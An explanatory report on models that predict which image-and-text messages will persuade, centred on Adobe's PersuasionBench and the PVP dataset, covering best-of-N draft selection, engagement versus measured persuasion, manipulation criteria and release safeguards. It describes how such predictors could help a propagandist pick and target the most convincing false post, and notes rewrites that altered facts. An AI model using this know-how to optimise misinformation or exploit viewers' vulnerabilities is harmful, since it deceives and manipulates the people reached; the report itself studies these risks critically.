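# Models that predict which image-and-text campaigns will persuade: marketing use and misuse for targeted misinformation

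## What persuasion predictors do and what makes a use harmful

A persuasion predictor is a model that estimates how strongly a message, which can be text, an image or both, will persuade the people who see it. Some predictors also take a description of the audience. The output is a persuasiveness score, which people use mainly to choose between drafts before they pay to publish one. Advertisers tested their copy on samples of the public long before such models existed, and a predictor does a similar job in seconds without a test audience.

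A shoe company and a propagandist can use the same predictor in the same way. The company has 20 drafts of an advertisement for a running shoe. Some show a runner in the rain, some lead with the price, and some quote a doctor on knees. The propagandist has 20 drafts of a post falsely claiming that a town's tap water is poisoned. Each runs all 20 drafts through the model and publishes the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N selection, with N equal to 20. The predictor is therefore dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, in this case without any change to the model.

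### Inputs, labels and scores

Many advertisements split their message between words and picture, so a predictor that uses only one of them can miss the point. *Equal But Not The Same* (Zhang, Hwa and Kovashka, 2018) describes an anti-smoking advertisement that pictures increasingly short cigarettes. The words never mention smoking, and the picture alone does not suggest a shortened life, so the argument is clear only when the two are combined. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can in principle score the whole advertisement.

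The description of the audience is the input that makes targeting possible. Targeting means choosing different messages for different people according to their traits or past behavior. Marketers did this by hand long before they had models. *Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of footwear, which marketers sell to different groups with different appeals.

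The meaning of the score depends on the label, which is the outcome attached to each past message in the training data, rather than on either of these inputs. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the labels record which persuasion strategies an advertisement uses, not whether it persuaded anyone. Research assistants marked 3,000 advertising images with up to three strategies each, from a list of 20 that includes scarcity, social proof and appeals to authority, and the model learned to recognize those strategies. It can identify a shoe advertisement that relies on scarcity, but its training data don't include whether the advertisement sold any shoes. Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that they study the attempt to persuade and leave the audience's response for later work.

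Of the several kinds of label that record a response, engagement (likes, clicks, shares or viewing time) is the easiest to collect. Many predictors learn from it because platforms log billions of these responses. PersuasionBench, a benchmark (a set of tasks and data) for measuring how persuasive language models are, also relies on likes. But a like often comes from someone who already agreed, and a click can come from curiosity or outrage. For example, if one shoe advertisement draws clicks from 3% of its viewers, nearly all of them runners who were about to buy that shoe anyway, and another draws clicks from 1%, nearly all of them people who had never heard of the brand, the first has three times the click-through rate (the share of viewers who click) but may have caused fewer sales.

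A more direct label is self-rated persuasiveness, which researchers collect by showing people a message and asking how convincing they find it. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* summarizes the dispute over whether these ratings track real effects. Critics object that a correlation across people is the wrong evidence for a marketer who wants to rank drafts. If the people who rate every advertisement highly are also the people whom every advertisement moves, ratings and attitude change will correlate strongly across people, even though the draft with the higher average rating may be less persuasive. In support of the ratings, Ma and colleagues followed participants over time in a randomized study and found that vaping-prevention advertisements that participants rated as more persuasive at the start left them less susceptible to vaping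 much later.

The remaining label is measured attitude change. Researchers randomly assign people to see either the message or something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the treatment effect. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an unusually large archive of these tests, with 146 experiments on 617 video advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. In 2018 and 2020, 51 American campaigns commissioned the experiments from the company Swayable. Respondents watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service announcement, for example about texting while driving, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

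Of all these labels, the treatment effect is closest to what "persuasion" means, but it is expensive to measure, so there is little data to train on. It also doesn't show whether a message would win attention, because the survey puts the video in front of respondents. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they listen (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). Engagement at least partly measures whether a message won attention. A draft can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a claim that a model "predicts persuasion" means little unless one knows which measure it was trained on.

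### The arithmetic of picking the best draft

How much does the highest-scoring draft actually gain its sender? The answer takes three quantities. The spread of true effects, written τ, is the standard deviation of the drafts' real treatment effects. The correlation r measures how closely scores track those effects, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect). The last quantity, m, is the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If scores and true effects are jointly normal across drafts, then

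expected gain over the average draft = r × τ × m

The highest score among 20 drafts is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean score, so m is 1.87. Because scores and true effects have a correlation of r, the top-scoring draft's true effect is, on average, r × 1.87 standard deviations above the mean effect. Multiplying by τ converts this to percentage points.

With a spread of 1 percentage point, a predictor with r = 0.25 gains 0.47 points, one with r = 0.5 gains 0.93, and a perfect predictor would gain 1.87. Doubling r doubles the gain, but adding drafts helps less, since m rises only to about 2.51 with 100 drafts and about 3.24 with 1,000. Someone who can generate drafts for free will therefore soon gain more from a better predictor than from more drafts.

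Hewitt and colleagues provide some of the best figures on how much political video advertisements vary in their effects. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 tests, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidential one, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the true effects were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, or about half the average effect (the article's text gives 1.5 for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects). At that ratio, using a predictor with r = 0.5 to choose among 20 drafts would yield an advertisement nearly 50% more effective than the average one. With r = 0.25, the gain would be about 24%.

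These figures are probably generous for a single sender, whose drafts tend to resemble each other. Within individual experiments, the estimated spread falls to about 1.3, 0.4 and 0.3 points, and the confidence interval for the middle estimate extends to zero. According to the errata, effects in surveys were also about 100 times those in the field for the 2020 races below the presidential one. At that ratio, a gain of 0.47 points in a survey becomes roughly 0.005 points in the field, or about 47 people per million. The benefit of a predictor therefore grows with the reach its user already has. Hewitt and colleagues similarly conclude that experiments mainly benefit campaigns with the money to run the winning advertisement at scale.

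An experiment measures persuasion directly, but a predictor avoids most of the cost. On a yes-or-no vote question that splits the public evenly, if the drafts' effects have a spread of 1 point, a test needs roughly 830 respondents per draft before its ranking tracks the true effects at r = 0.5. Testing 20 drafts would therefore take about 17,000 people and cost some $42,000 at the $2.50 per respondent that Hewitt and colleagues use in their simulations. Matching a predictor with r = 0.25 takes about 170 respondents per draft and some $8,000 in total. Adjusting for the respondents' party lowers these numbers, and a smaller spread raises them. *Determining Sample Size for Pretesting Comparative Effectiveness of Advertising Copies*, which predates today's models by decades, weighs the cost of a larger sample against the cost of choosing the wrong advertisement. A predictor also spares a propagandist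 from showing 20 versions of a lie to paid respondents, any of whom might report them.

General design rules and professional experience are cheaper than testing messages, but they are weak guides to what will persuade. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The average difference between options was typically equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, and the option that did better on average could easily do worse in the next application. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that campaign practitioners did no better than members of the public at predicting which of 172 political messages would persuade.

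The same unpredictability should worry anyone who trains a model, because an r measured on last year's messages may not hold for this year's. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for tone, messenger, emotion and other features. Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election, and features that predicted success in one election often failed to do so in another.

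The formula r × τ × m has no term for whether the message is true, so a shoe company and a propagandist with the same three values get the same gain. Truth can affect the gain only indirectly, by changing one of those values. A sender who need not keep to the facts can make more claims, so the drafts may vary more and τ may be larger. A model trained on honest advertisements may judge false ones poorly, which would lower r. Neither effect is a safeguard, since the first would increase the gain and a propagandist could correct the second with suitable training data.

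### What separates harmful uses from harmless ones

If a predictor makes the same calculation for a marketer as for someone spreading misinformation, the difference between the two uses must lie in the message, the sender and the audience. Five criteria cover most of that difference: whether the content is true, whether the sender is open about who is speaking, whether the message exploits a weakness, whether it serves the audience's interests, and who is harmed if it does not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, separates process harms, which lie in how a message persuades, from outcome harms, which follow from what people then do. The first three criteria concern process and the last two concern outcome.

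El-Sayed and colleagues divide the process of persuasion into two categories. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation more narrowly, as intentionally and covertly steering another person's decision by targeting and exploiting that person's vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. A threat may be wrong, but it is not manipulation on this account because the victim knows what is going on.

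A persuasion predictor exposes a gap between the two definitions. Suppose the shoe company's top-scoring draft works because it makes people ashamed of their bodies. The marketer who picked it saw 20 numbers and took the largest, with no idea why that draft came out on top. Did the marketer intentionally exploit a vulnerability? It is hard to say so, and Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by how it is likely to work on people, so their definition covers the case whatever the marketer had in mind. That makes it the better fit for best-of-N selection, which favors whatever scores well and is indifferent to whether a draft works through reasons or through shame. (Legislators in the EU and the US have written definitions of their own.)

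Truth alone does not determine whether a use is harmful, though it is the criterion most people consider first. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is such content spread with intent to deceive. The post about poisoned water is disinformation if its sender knows it is false, and misinformation if a frightened neighbor believes it and passes it on. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Online Manipulation* that someone can manipulate people using only facts, by stressing irrelevant ones or framing them misleadingly. Commercial uses can also be harmful. If a shoe company invents a medical benefit, a good predictor will help it find the most convincing wording for the false claim.

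Openness about the sender matters because people discount a message according to its source. A reader who sees the shoe company's name knows the company wants to sell shoes, but a reader who sees a post from a propagandist posing as a worried local mother gets no warning of the motive behind it. El-Sayed and colleagues classify misrepresented identity and false authority as deception. They rank deception and manipulative strategies, such as threats and scapegoating, as carrying the highest risk of harm.

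The audience input becomes a worry when it is used to exploit people's weaknesses. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook denied that it offered such information for targeting advertisements but, as Susser and colleagues observe, did not deny that somebody could use it to influence the teenagers. Targeting by itself is less worrying. El-Sayed and colleagues put personalization at the bottom of their risk ranking because giving people the reasons that bear on their own situation respects their judgment. For example, recommending a train for its speed to a traveler in a hurry, and for its lower emissions to one who worries about the climate, wrongs neither of them.

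The two uses seem to differ most in how they affect the audience's interests. Runners who buy the shoe get a product, while people who believe the post become needlessly afraid of their tap water. But a good result does not show that the process was fair. Susser and colleagues imagine a person who wants to drink less, and whose friends secretly plan to flood that person's social media feed with articles about alcohol and weight gain. The person stays sober, as they had hoped, but on this account the friends have still manipulated them. Honest argument can also lead to harm when nobody in the conversation knows a relevant fact.

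A buyer whose shoes fall apart loses money and can stop buying the brand, but false claims about a town's water or an election also hurt people who never believed them. Honest advertising can harm other people too. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a traveler persuaded by speed chooses a private jet, and everyone else shares the pollution. Susser and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate some interference with their choices as consumers but should want less of it in politics, where, in their view, individual autonomy plays a more fundamental role. By that standard, a predictor with a given r deserves closer scrutiny when used in an election than when used to sell shoes, even if every message is true.

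The criteria can conflict, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client in the same session. Graphic warnings on cigarette packs are a harder case. The content is true, the source is disclosed and the smoker stands to benefit, but the pictures work partly through fear and disgust. El-Sayed and colleagues list stirring negative emotions among manipulative strategies. However, they define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, which a true warning does not do, and they accept that emotion has a place in sound decisions. Their scheme therefore doesn't clearly settle whether the warnings are manipulative. Susser and colleagues say the warnings are not, because an ordinary smoker sees at once why they are there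 and roughly how they work. They add that the same warnings would be manipulative if it emerged that the alcohol industry had paid officials to print them to turn smokers into drinkers, because the true pictures would then have a hidden purpose.

If the health agency uses a persuasion predictor to score 20 true pictures and prints the winner on every pack, little changes, because any smoker can still see what the picture is for. But the agency could also infer from browsing records which smokers are prone to anxiety and send each of them online the picture that scores highest for anxious people. Every picture would still be true and signed by the agency, but the smokers couldn't easily discover that it was chosen because of their anxiety. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that personalization makes fear-based manipulation more effective on such people. Under Susser and colleagues' definition,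 this use is manipulation, though they would allow that the benefit might justify it if the agency counts the loss of autonomy as a real harm. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite the philosopher Michael Klenk, who argues that there are counterexamples to the premise that manipulation must be hidden. If he is right, the agency would need to defend even the picture on every pack, because being open about its purpose doesn't rule out manipulation.

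## PersuasionBench: a marketing model published with proposed limits on misuse

Adobe sells software for making advertisements and running marketing campaigns, so it has a use for a model that can predict which draft will do better. A team in its media and data science research group built one and posted the results online in October 2024, along with a plan for limiting misuse. A machine-learning conference later published the work as *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025). Besides PersuasionBench, the paper introduces PersuasionArena, a tournament in which models compete to write more persuasive posts.

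The project grew out of earlier work at Adobe. In *Large Content and Behavior Models to Understand, Simulate, and Optimize Content*, Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) observed that the text used to train language models rarely records how readers reacted. For example, a model can learn how people write emails from an archive of 600,000 Enron emails, but not whether anyone opened them. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore added likes, views and clicks to the training text next to the content, using YouTube videos, tweets from 10,135 company accounts and in-house marketing emails. The resulting model could predict the reaction to a post, or write a post intended to get a desired reaction. PersuasionBench keeps both tasks and adds a comparison between similar posts.

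### Comparing a company with itself

Likes depend heavily on who is posting. A famous brand's dullest post can get more likes than a small shop's best one, so a model trained on raw like counts would mostly learn to recognize famous brands. The Adobe team therefore compared posts from the same company. Suppose the shoe company posts about the same running shoe on May 3 and again on May 20, in different words, and the later post gets far more likes. The sender, platform and product are the same, and the followers have hardly changed, so the wording or the picture is a plausible cause of the difference. Singh and colleagues coined the word "transsuasion" for turning the weaker post into the stronger one. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) used the same design a decade earlier when they released *Cornell Natural-Experiment Tweet Pairs v1.0*, which contains pairs of tweets matched by author and topic,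 with retweets as the outcome.

To build the pairs, Singh and colleagues started with 168 million tweets that companies posted between 2007 and January 2023, when Twitter closed the access researchers had used. They dropped replies, tweets from before 2015, tweets of fewer than five words and tweets with fewer than four likes, which left 13.2 million. Then they removed news outlets, accounts that posted more than ten times a day and accounts that did not belong to organizations, which left about 3.9 million tweets from 2,245 accounts. Two of these tweets form a pair if they come from the same account within 45 days, score as very similar on an automatic measure, and differ by at least 40 percentile points in likes. This produced about 1.57 million pairs, though a single tweet can appear in up to 20 of them.

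The pairs are grouped by what changes between the two posts. In about 265,000 pairs, only the text differs. In the largest group, about 701,000, at least one post has an image, and in about 40,000 the task is to improve the image. In another 241,000, the posts stress different aspects of the same web page. For example, one iPhone advertisement might focus on the battery and another on the camera.

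However, the model received only a caption and keywords for each image, which a separate vision-language model wrote. The 2023 model had processed the pictures themselves as well as captions. Using only text limits what the predictor can learn about advertisements that argue visually. If the caption for the anti-smoking picture of shrinking cigarettes read "a row of cigarettes", it would leave out the argument. To improve an image, the model wrote a caption for a better one. For the published illustrations, Adobe's image generator, Firefly, made the pictures from these captions.

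Singh and colleagues assume that the content caused the difference in likes, and they carefully checked one rival explanation, the time of posting. The hour and day of posting explained 11% of the variation in an account's likes in the unfiltered data, but only 1.3% in the final data. The controls they list do not cover paid promotion, a share by a celebrity, or Twitter's ranking system showing one post to more people, any of which could give one of two nearly identical posts many more likes. Because of the cut-off at four likes, the model also learned little about posts that failed completely, which marketers presumably want to avoid.

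### Picking the better post

In the simplest test, the predictor is given both posts in a pair and chooses the one with more likes. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues ran the test on pairs they had held out at random, on companies absent from the training data, and on posts from a later period. They compared general-purpose models, given a few worked examples, with their own models, which they made by training Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), further on about 3 million of the tweets.

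| Model | Random pairs | New companies | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters, 5 examples | 50.1% | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4, 10 examples | 56.2% | 55.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10 examples | 62.1% | 61.9% | 59.7% |
| Adobe's model, 7 billion parameters | 74.1% | 68.0% | 63.3% |
| Adobe's model, 13 billion parameters | 80.9% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

Before the extra training, Vicuna performed at about chance. Afterwards it beat GPT-4o by 15 to 19 points, and it continued to perform well on companies that were not in its training data. The pairs contributed little to this improvement. A version trained only to predict likes from posts and to write posts for a given number of likes still reached 76% to 78% accuracy. Anyone with a large collection of posts and their like counts could therefore get most of the benefit without building pairs.

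If scores and likes are jointly normal, and the test pairs are random apart from the required gap of 40 percentile points, GPT-4o's 60% to 62% corresponds to an r of about 0.2 in the selection formula r × τ × m, and the trained model's 77% to 81% corresponds to about 0.5. An appendix mentions a minimum gap of 20 points instead of 40, which would raise both estimates somewhat. The gap makes the test easier than a marketer's choice because it excludes close calls. On random pairs with no minimum gap, a predictor with r = 0.5 would be right only 67% of the time. An r of 0.5 is still high for a prediction about human behavior, but it measures only the correlation with likes.

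The newest general-purpose model that the conference version tests on the pairs is GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is now several generations old. Today's models very likely do better than 62%, but how much better is unknown.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, presented at the same conference in 2026, evaluates more recent models as persuaders and trains some of them to persuade. That is a different skill from predicting which of two posts will do better. Meanwhile, predictors trained on reactions have moved from company tweets to paid advertising. *Resources for Persuasion Research*, a guide on the website of PersuasionBench researcher Yaman Singla, lists ALPHA, a model that learns from reactions to social media campaigns. ALPHA also has an extended version with 50 million pairs of advertisements and responses.

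### Marketers' budgets as forecasts

A predictor would add little if marketers could already tell which advertisements would succeed. Singh and colleagues tested this with a Fortune 500 company whose marketers ran more than 1,000 advertisements over about a year, on a budget of over $10 million. They treated how much money the marketers put into each advertisement as a sign of confidence in it, and correlated that amount with the results. The correlations were 0.04 with impressions (the number of times people were shown the advertisement), 0.08 with clicks, 0.05 with cost per click, 0.19 with cost per thousand impressions and 0.21 with cost per purchase.

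In their preprint, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) described this as no statistically significant correlation. That was wrong, because every p-value in their table is close to zero. The correlations are weak but present, and the conference version changed the wording to "no or low". Correlations this small would need roughly 47,000 observations to be so significant, so the rows are probably something like daily records rather than single advertisements.

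Budgets are also a poor measure of what marketers believe. A company may spend heavily on a product launch because the launch matters, regardless of what anyone thinks of the advertisement. Higher spending normally buys more impressions, so a correlation of 0.04 between budget and impressions suggests that the data mix very different kinds of campaign. The result is consistent with the finding that political practitioners forecast no better than the public, but on its own it is weak evidence that marketers cannot tell a good advertisement from a bad one.

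### From likes to persuasion

Singh and colleagues expected the objection that their model predicts engagement rather than persuasion. They reply that what it learned from likes carried over to four tasks it had never trained on. These tasks vary widely in how closely they relate to persuasion.

One task is to sort 2,187 posts from a company blog into low, medium and high groups by number of views and by reading time. Given five examples, the best Adobe model got 68.8% right on views and 50.9% on reading time, close to the 70.4% and 50.1% that GPT-4 got with ten examples. The three groups hold 30%, 50% and 20% of the posts, so if the test posts follow that split, a model that always answered "medium" would score 50%, not the 33% that Singh and colleagues give as chance. By that standard, the models did clearly better than chance on views but barely better on reading time. According to the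 printed instructions, they were given the title, author, date and tags, but not the post itself.

Another task uses votes from an application that writes social media captions, released to more than 20,000 users. The model predicted whether a user would vote a caption up or down. Given five examples, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. The voters were the people who had requested the captions, and the reasons they could choose from included that the tool had understood the request and that the caption was ready to use. The votes therefore measure satisfaction with a writing tool, not persuasion.

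The task closest to targeting involves brands with separate accounts for different countries. Models had to choose which of a brand's accounts a given post suited. The Adobe model was right 54% of the time, GPT-4 58% and GPT-4o 59%, compared with 10% for chance. GPT-4o also did better than the Adobe model at rewriting a post for another country's audience. Training on likes therefore gave the small Adobe model no advantage in matching messages to audiences, the skill that targeted misinformation would need. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the effect of a rewrite depends on the audience.

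Only the remaining task uses measured changes of opinion. In 2024 Anthropic asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them an argument for it, and asked again. Singh and colleagues had models predict the final opinion from the starting opinion and the argument. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.07 for untrained Vicuna to 0.47 for the Adobe model, a large improvement and the best evidence they have. But GPT-4o, without any special training on likes, scored 0.51. A model could also score well by repeating the starting opinion if most people barely changed their minds. Showing that the model can predict persuasion would require correlating its predictions with the change in opinion, which Singh and colleagues do not report.

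They also point out that PersuasionArena ranks models in much the same order as these other tasks do. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 0.69, which means that about 85% of pairs of models come out in the same order. This supports using the tournament to compare models, but it gives much less support for using it to score messages, because a more capable model will tend to do better at nearly everything, including tasks that have little in common.

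Likes can be a poor measure of persuasion because they often come from people who already agree. Swayable's *Viral Political Ads May Not Be As Persuasive As You Think* compares Facebook engagement with randomized tests of persuasion for 18 videos on progressive causes. Swayable sells such tests, so it has a financial interest in the result. One video supported DACA, the program that shields from deportation many immigrants who came to the United States as children. After watching it, the most conservative viewers supported DACA less than the comparison group did, an effect that likes from supporters would not show.

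A model that predicts likes well may predict persuasion poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that likes and persuasive effect correlate at 0.3 across a company's drafts, and that the model's predictions are related to persuasion only through likes. If its predictions correlate with likes at 0.5, they correlate with persuasive effect at only 0.15. Using the model to choose the best of 20 drafts would then gain 0.28 standard deviations in persuasive effect, compared with 0.93 if the correlation were 0.5. The full 0.5 still applies for a marketer who wants likes or a propagandist who mainly wants a false story to spread, so the weakness of likes as a measure of persuasion is only partly reassuring.

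### A judge trained on the answers

The model can also rewrite posts, but the evidence for this ability is weaker. Nobody knows how many likes a rewritten post would have received, so Singh and colleagues trained another model, called the Oracle, to judge the rewrites. The Oracle was built from the same 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as their own model, using the training method that had worked best for that model, and was trained on the whole dataset, including the posts set aside for testing. The researchers then compared models in pairs, used the Oracle to predict which model's rewrite would do better, and converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess.

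In the tournament, the original low-like posts scored 979 and the more popular posts paired with them scored 1357. Adobe's best model scored 1304, GPT-4o 1251, GPT-4 1213 and untrained Vicuna 877. Singh and colleagues write in the abstract that GPT-4o loses only 36% of the time against the best human persuader, but their ratings imply that it wins about 35% of the time and loses about 65%. The "human persuader" is the more popular post in each pair, and the tournament includes no human reactions to the rewrites.

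Singh and colleagues defend the Oracle as a measure of performance under ideal conditions, and say that its rankings agree with the human evaluations. Training on the test posts may matter less than it seems to, because the Oracle picks the right post in only 81% to 82% of real pairs, hardly more than the model that never saw them. A more serious problem is that a model trained on the same likes by the same method as the Oracle will probably share its mistakes. Its rewrites can then score well by appealing to a quirk of the Oracle that no reader has, an advantage that GPT-4o and GPT-4 lacked.

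Rewriting posts to get more likes can also introduce false claims without anyone intending it. Singh and colleagues report that their model kept the facts consistent 94% of the time, while a separate check by GPT-4o found a factual match of 88.3%. On those figures, between one in 17 and one in 9 rewrites altered a fact. A shoe company that published the model's rewrites without checking them could make a false claim about its shoe because the model predicted that version would get more likes.

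### The argument for publishing

Singh and colleagues name misuses that include spreading misinformation, influencing people's politics and manipulating consumers. They argue that society has to understand these risks to reduce them, but that the most direct way to study them, such as running a real disinformation campaign with AI, would cause the harm being studied. They therefore used only past tweets and controlled tests.

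They then argue that measuring persuasive language does more good than harm, because it makes people more aware of persuasion and helps others develop defenses. In support, they cite the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which raises the same worry about teaching people to speak persuasively. The argument has some force for the benchmark. A laboratory needs a test to find out whether its new model is unusually persuasive, and it will use a cheap automatic test more often than a survey that costs thousands of dollars.

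The defensive case for publishing PersuasionBench is weaker for its training set and training recipe than for its test questions. Defenders need the questions to measure models, but they have much less need of the recipe, which raised a freely available model's score from 877 to 1304 on the group's own scale. Attackers also have an advantage in timing, because they can score 20 drafts before anyone sees them, while defenders usually see only the published one. However, a propagandist with a few active accounts can already post several versions and count the likes, so the predictor mostly saves time and reduces exposure. Singh and colleagues do not weigh these considerations against each other, and none of their experiments tests whether the benchmark helps anyone defend against persuasion.

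### The promised limits and the public record

The team promised three safeguards. An acceptable use policy would ban spam and fraud, deceptive content such as coordinated fake accounts, and political campaigning and lobbying. The team would release the data in batches of 20%, after the benchmark and the tournament, while tracking how persuasive the tournament's models had become. At first, people could use the data only inside a sandbox, a closed environment where the team could monitor their use.

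The policy would restrict use by purpose, so it would prohibit an honest campaign for a town council as well as a dishonest one. It would also ban presenting a model's output as human writing. Read strictly, that ban covers much ordinary marketing, because companies seldom say which of their posts a model wrote. The group said it would enforce the policy to the best of its abilities, but gave no method for detecting a breach once someone had a copy of the data.

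Releasing the data in batches lets the team stop if something goes wrong, but they cannot take back data already released. How much a partial release would limit misuse depends on how quickly a model learns. Singh and colleagues report that after half a pass through the training data, their model picked the right post 65% to 73% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did. Two or three batches might therefore be enough to train a useful predictor.

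The public record does not settle whether the group kept to the plan. In February 2025, four months after the preprint, Hugging Face's *Behavior In The Wild*, the group's page on a site for sharing models and data, listed no models and three datasets, none of which was PersuasionBench. By April 2026, LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources*, an independent list of research materials, included a PersuasionArena dataset of tweet pairs but did not mention batches or a sandbox. In June 2026, the terms of use on the project's own page, *Measuring and Improving Persuasive Abilities of Generative Models*, prohibited illegal, harmful, violent, racist or sexual uses and required users to follow the licenses of Twitter and Llama, the model family behind Vicuna. They did not ban political campaigning. These terms apply to an online service for evaluating the model, so a stricter policy for the data may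 exist elsewhere.

Some of the raw material was meant to be public in any case. Khandelwal and colleagues had announced in 2023 that they would release data from the same 168 million tweets, with like counts, although the version on Hugging Face had only about 24,600 rows in early 2025. The published article also explains how to filter and match the tweets. Limits on the finished pairs can slow down a person without data or technical skill, but they would do little against a group that has its own archive of posts. (Other developers' release limits raise similar problems.)

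### Small models and compute thresholds

Singh and colleagues also argue that regulating models by the amount of computation used to train them misses part of what matters, because their small model beat much larger ones at persuasion. The EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, both single out models partly by this measure, on the reasoning that more computation generally produces a more capable and so more dangerous model.

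The paper is right about the size of the gap between its model's training compute and the regulatory thresholds. The version of Vicuna it used is based on Meta's Llama 2, whose 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on a few million tweets adds well under 1%. The AI Act's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, about 60 times as many, and SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10²⁶.

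The PersuasionBench paper's evidence that size matters less than training is mixed. It compares a model trained on likes with general models that lacked this training, so the results show that the training helps a great deal, but not whether a larger model with the same training would do better. In the paper's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one by 7 to 15 points on the pairs. The paper describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as 13 to 100 times larger than its models, but OpenAI has not published their sizes, and the paper's table leaves them blank. GPT-4o came out ahead on Anthropic's data, the only test with measured opinions.

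Even so, a model far below any threshold in either law can be the best available at predicting which post will get more likes, and a propagandist could run it on a single good computer. Lowering the thresholds would be a clumsy remedy. To cover this model, the EU would have to cut its threshold about sixtyfold, which would also cover a great many models of similar size that nobody has trained to persuade.

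## The PVP dataset: scoring an image for a particular viewer

A like count adds up everyone's reactions, so a model trained on like counts cannot predict which people a post would persuade. Targeting requires data on how individuals reacted. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) released such data for images in *PVP*, short for Personalized Visual Persuasion. The dataset links 28,454 images to ratings by 2,521 people, along with each person's personality and values. The researchers then trained one model to predict how strongly an image would motivate a particular viewer, and another to design images for that viewer.

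### About four ratings per picture

The dataset is built around 596 messages, which are instructions such as "Do not smoke" or "Fasten your seatbelt". GPT-4o wrote them for 20 topics, 15 of which correspond to US government departments. The pictures for each message use nine persuasion strategies. Eight are positive and negative versions of four approaches, which show what other people would think of the viewer, how the viewer would feel, how others would feel, or other consequences. The ninth shows that many people already follow the instruction.

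GPT-4o wrote three reasons for each strategy. For each reason, the image generator DALL-E made one picture and Google Image Search supplied another. Checks on whether each picture conveyed its reason rejected 133,556 pictures from Google but only 1,931 from DALL-E, and raters scored DALL-E's pictures slightly higher. It is therefore easy to get 20 draft pictures for a message, and harder to choose among them. The researchers also removed Google images that contained much text, so PVP provides little evidence about advertisements that split their argument between words and picture.

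A Korean survey company recruited the raters evenly across genders and age groups from the twenties to the fifties. Each rater saw up to 54 pictures for a single message. They imagined that they did not already follow the message, and rated from 0 to 10 how much each picture made them want to follow it. They then filled in questionnaires on personality, basic values such as security and tradition, and moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty.

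The raters barely agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged -0.03, even after Kim and colleagues grouped the scores into low, middle and high. Kappa can miss some agreement, because a generous rater and a strict one can rank the pictures identically and still give them different scores. Kim and colleagues see the disagreement as the reason to personalize. If people really differ this much, a single score for the average viewer will be a poor guide to how a particular viewer responds.

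### Predicting one person's rating

The evaluator, PVP's persuasion predictor, takes a message, an image and the viewer's traits, and returns a score from 0 to 10. The traits are given as numbers, such as 4.0 for conformity and 4.5 for benevolence. The best version is Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 63,423 ratings. It receives GPT-4o's description of the image instead of the image itself. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's predictions and the ratings.

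| Model | Viewer traits supplied | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no extra training | Values | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini, given a description | Values | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, given the image | Values | 0.19 |
| Llama 3, trained on PVP | None | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, trained on PVP | Personality | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, trained on PVP | Moral concerns | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, trained on PVP | Values | 0.25 |

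Even with the best of these correlations, 0.25, the predictions account for only about 6% of the variation in ratings. The evaluator also predicts a viewer's actual rating poorly. Its typical error was 3.4 points, whereas always guessing the average would have given an error of about 3.2 if the ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 10. It did no worse on new messages, where the correlation was 0.30.

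The same model's correlation rose to 0.32 when the test included only images that the viewer had rated 0 to 2 or 8 to 10. That test is easier because it leaves out close cases, as PersuasionBench's pairs did.

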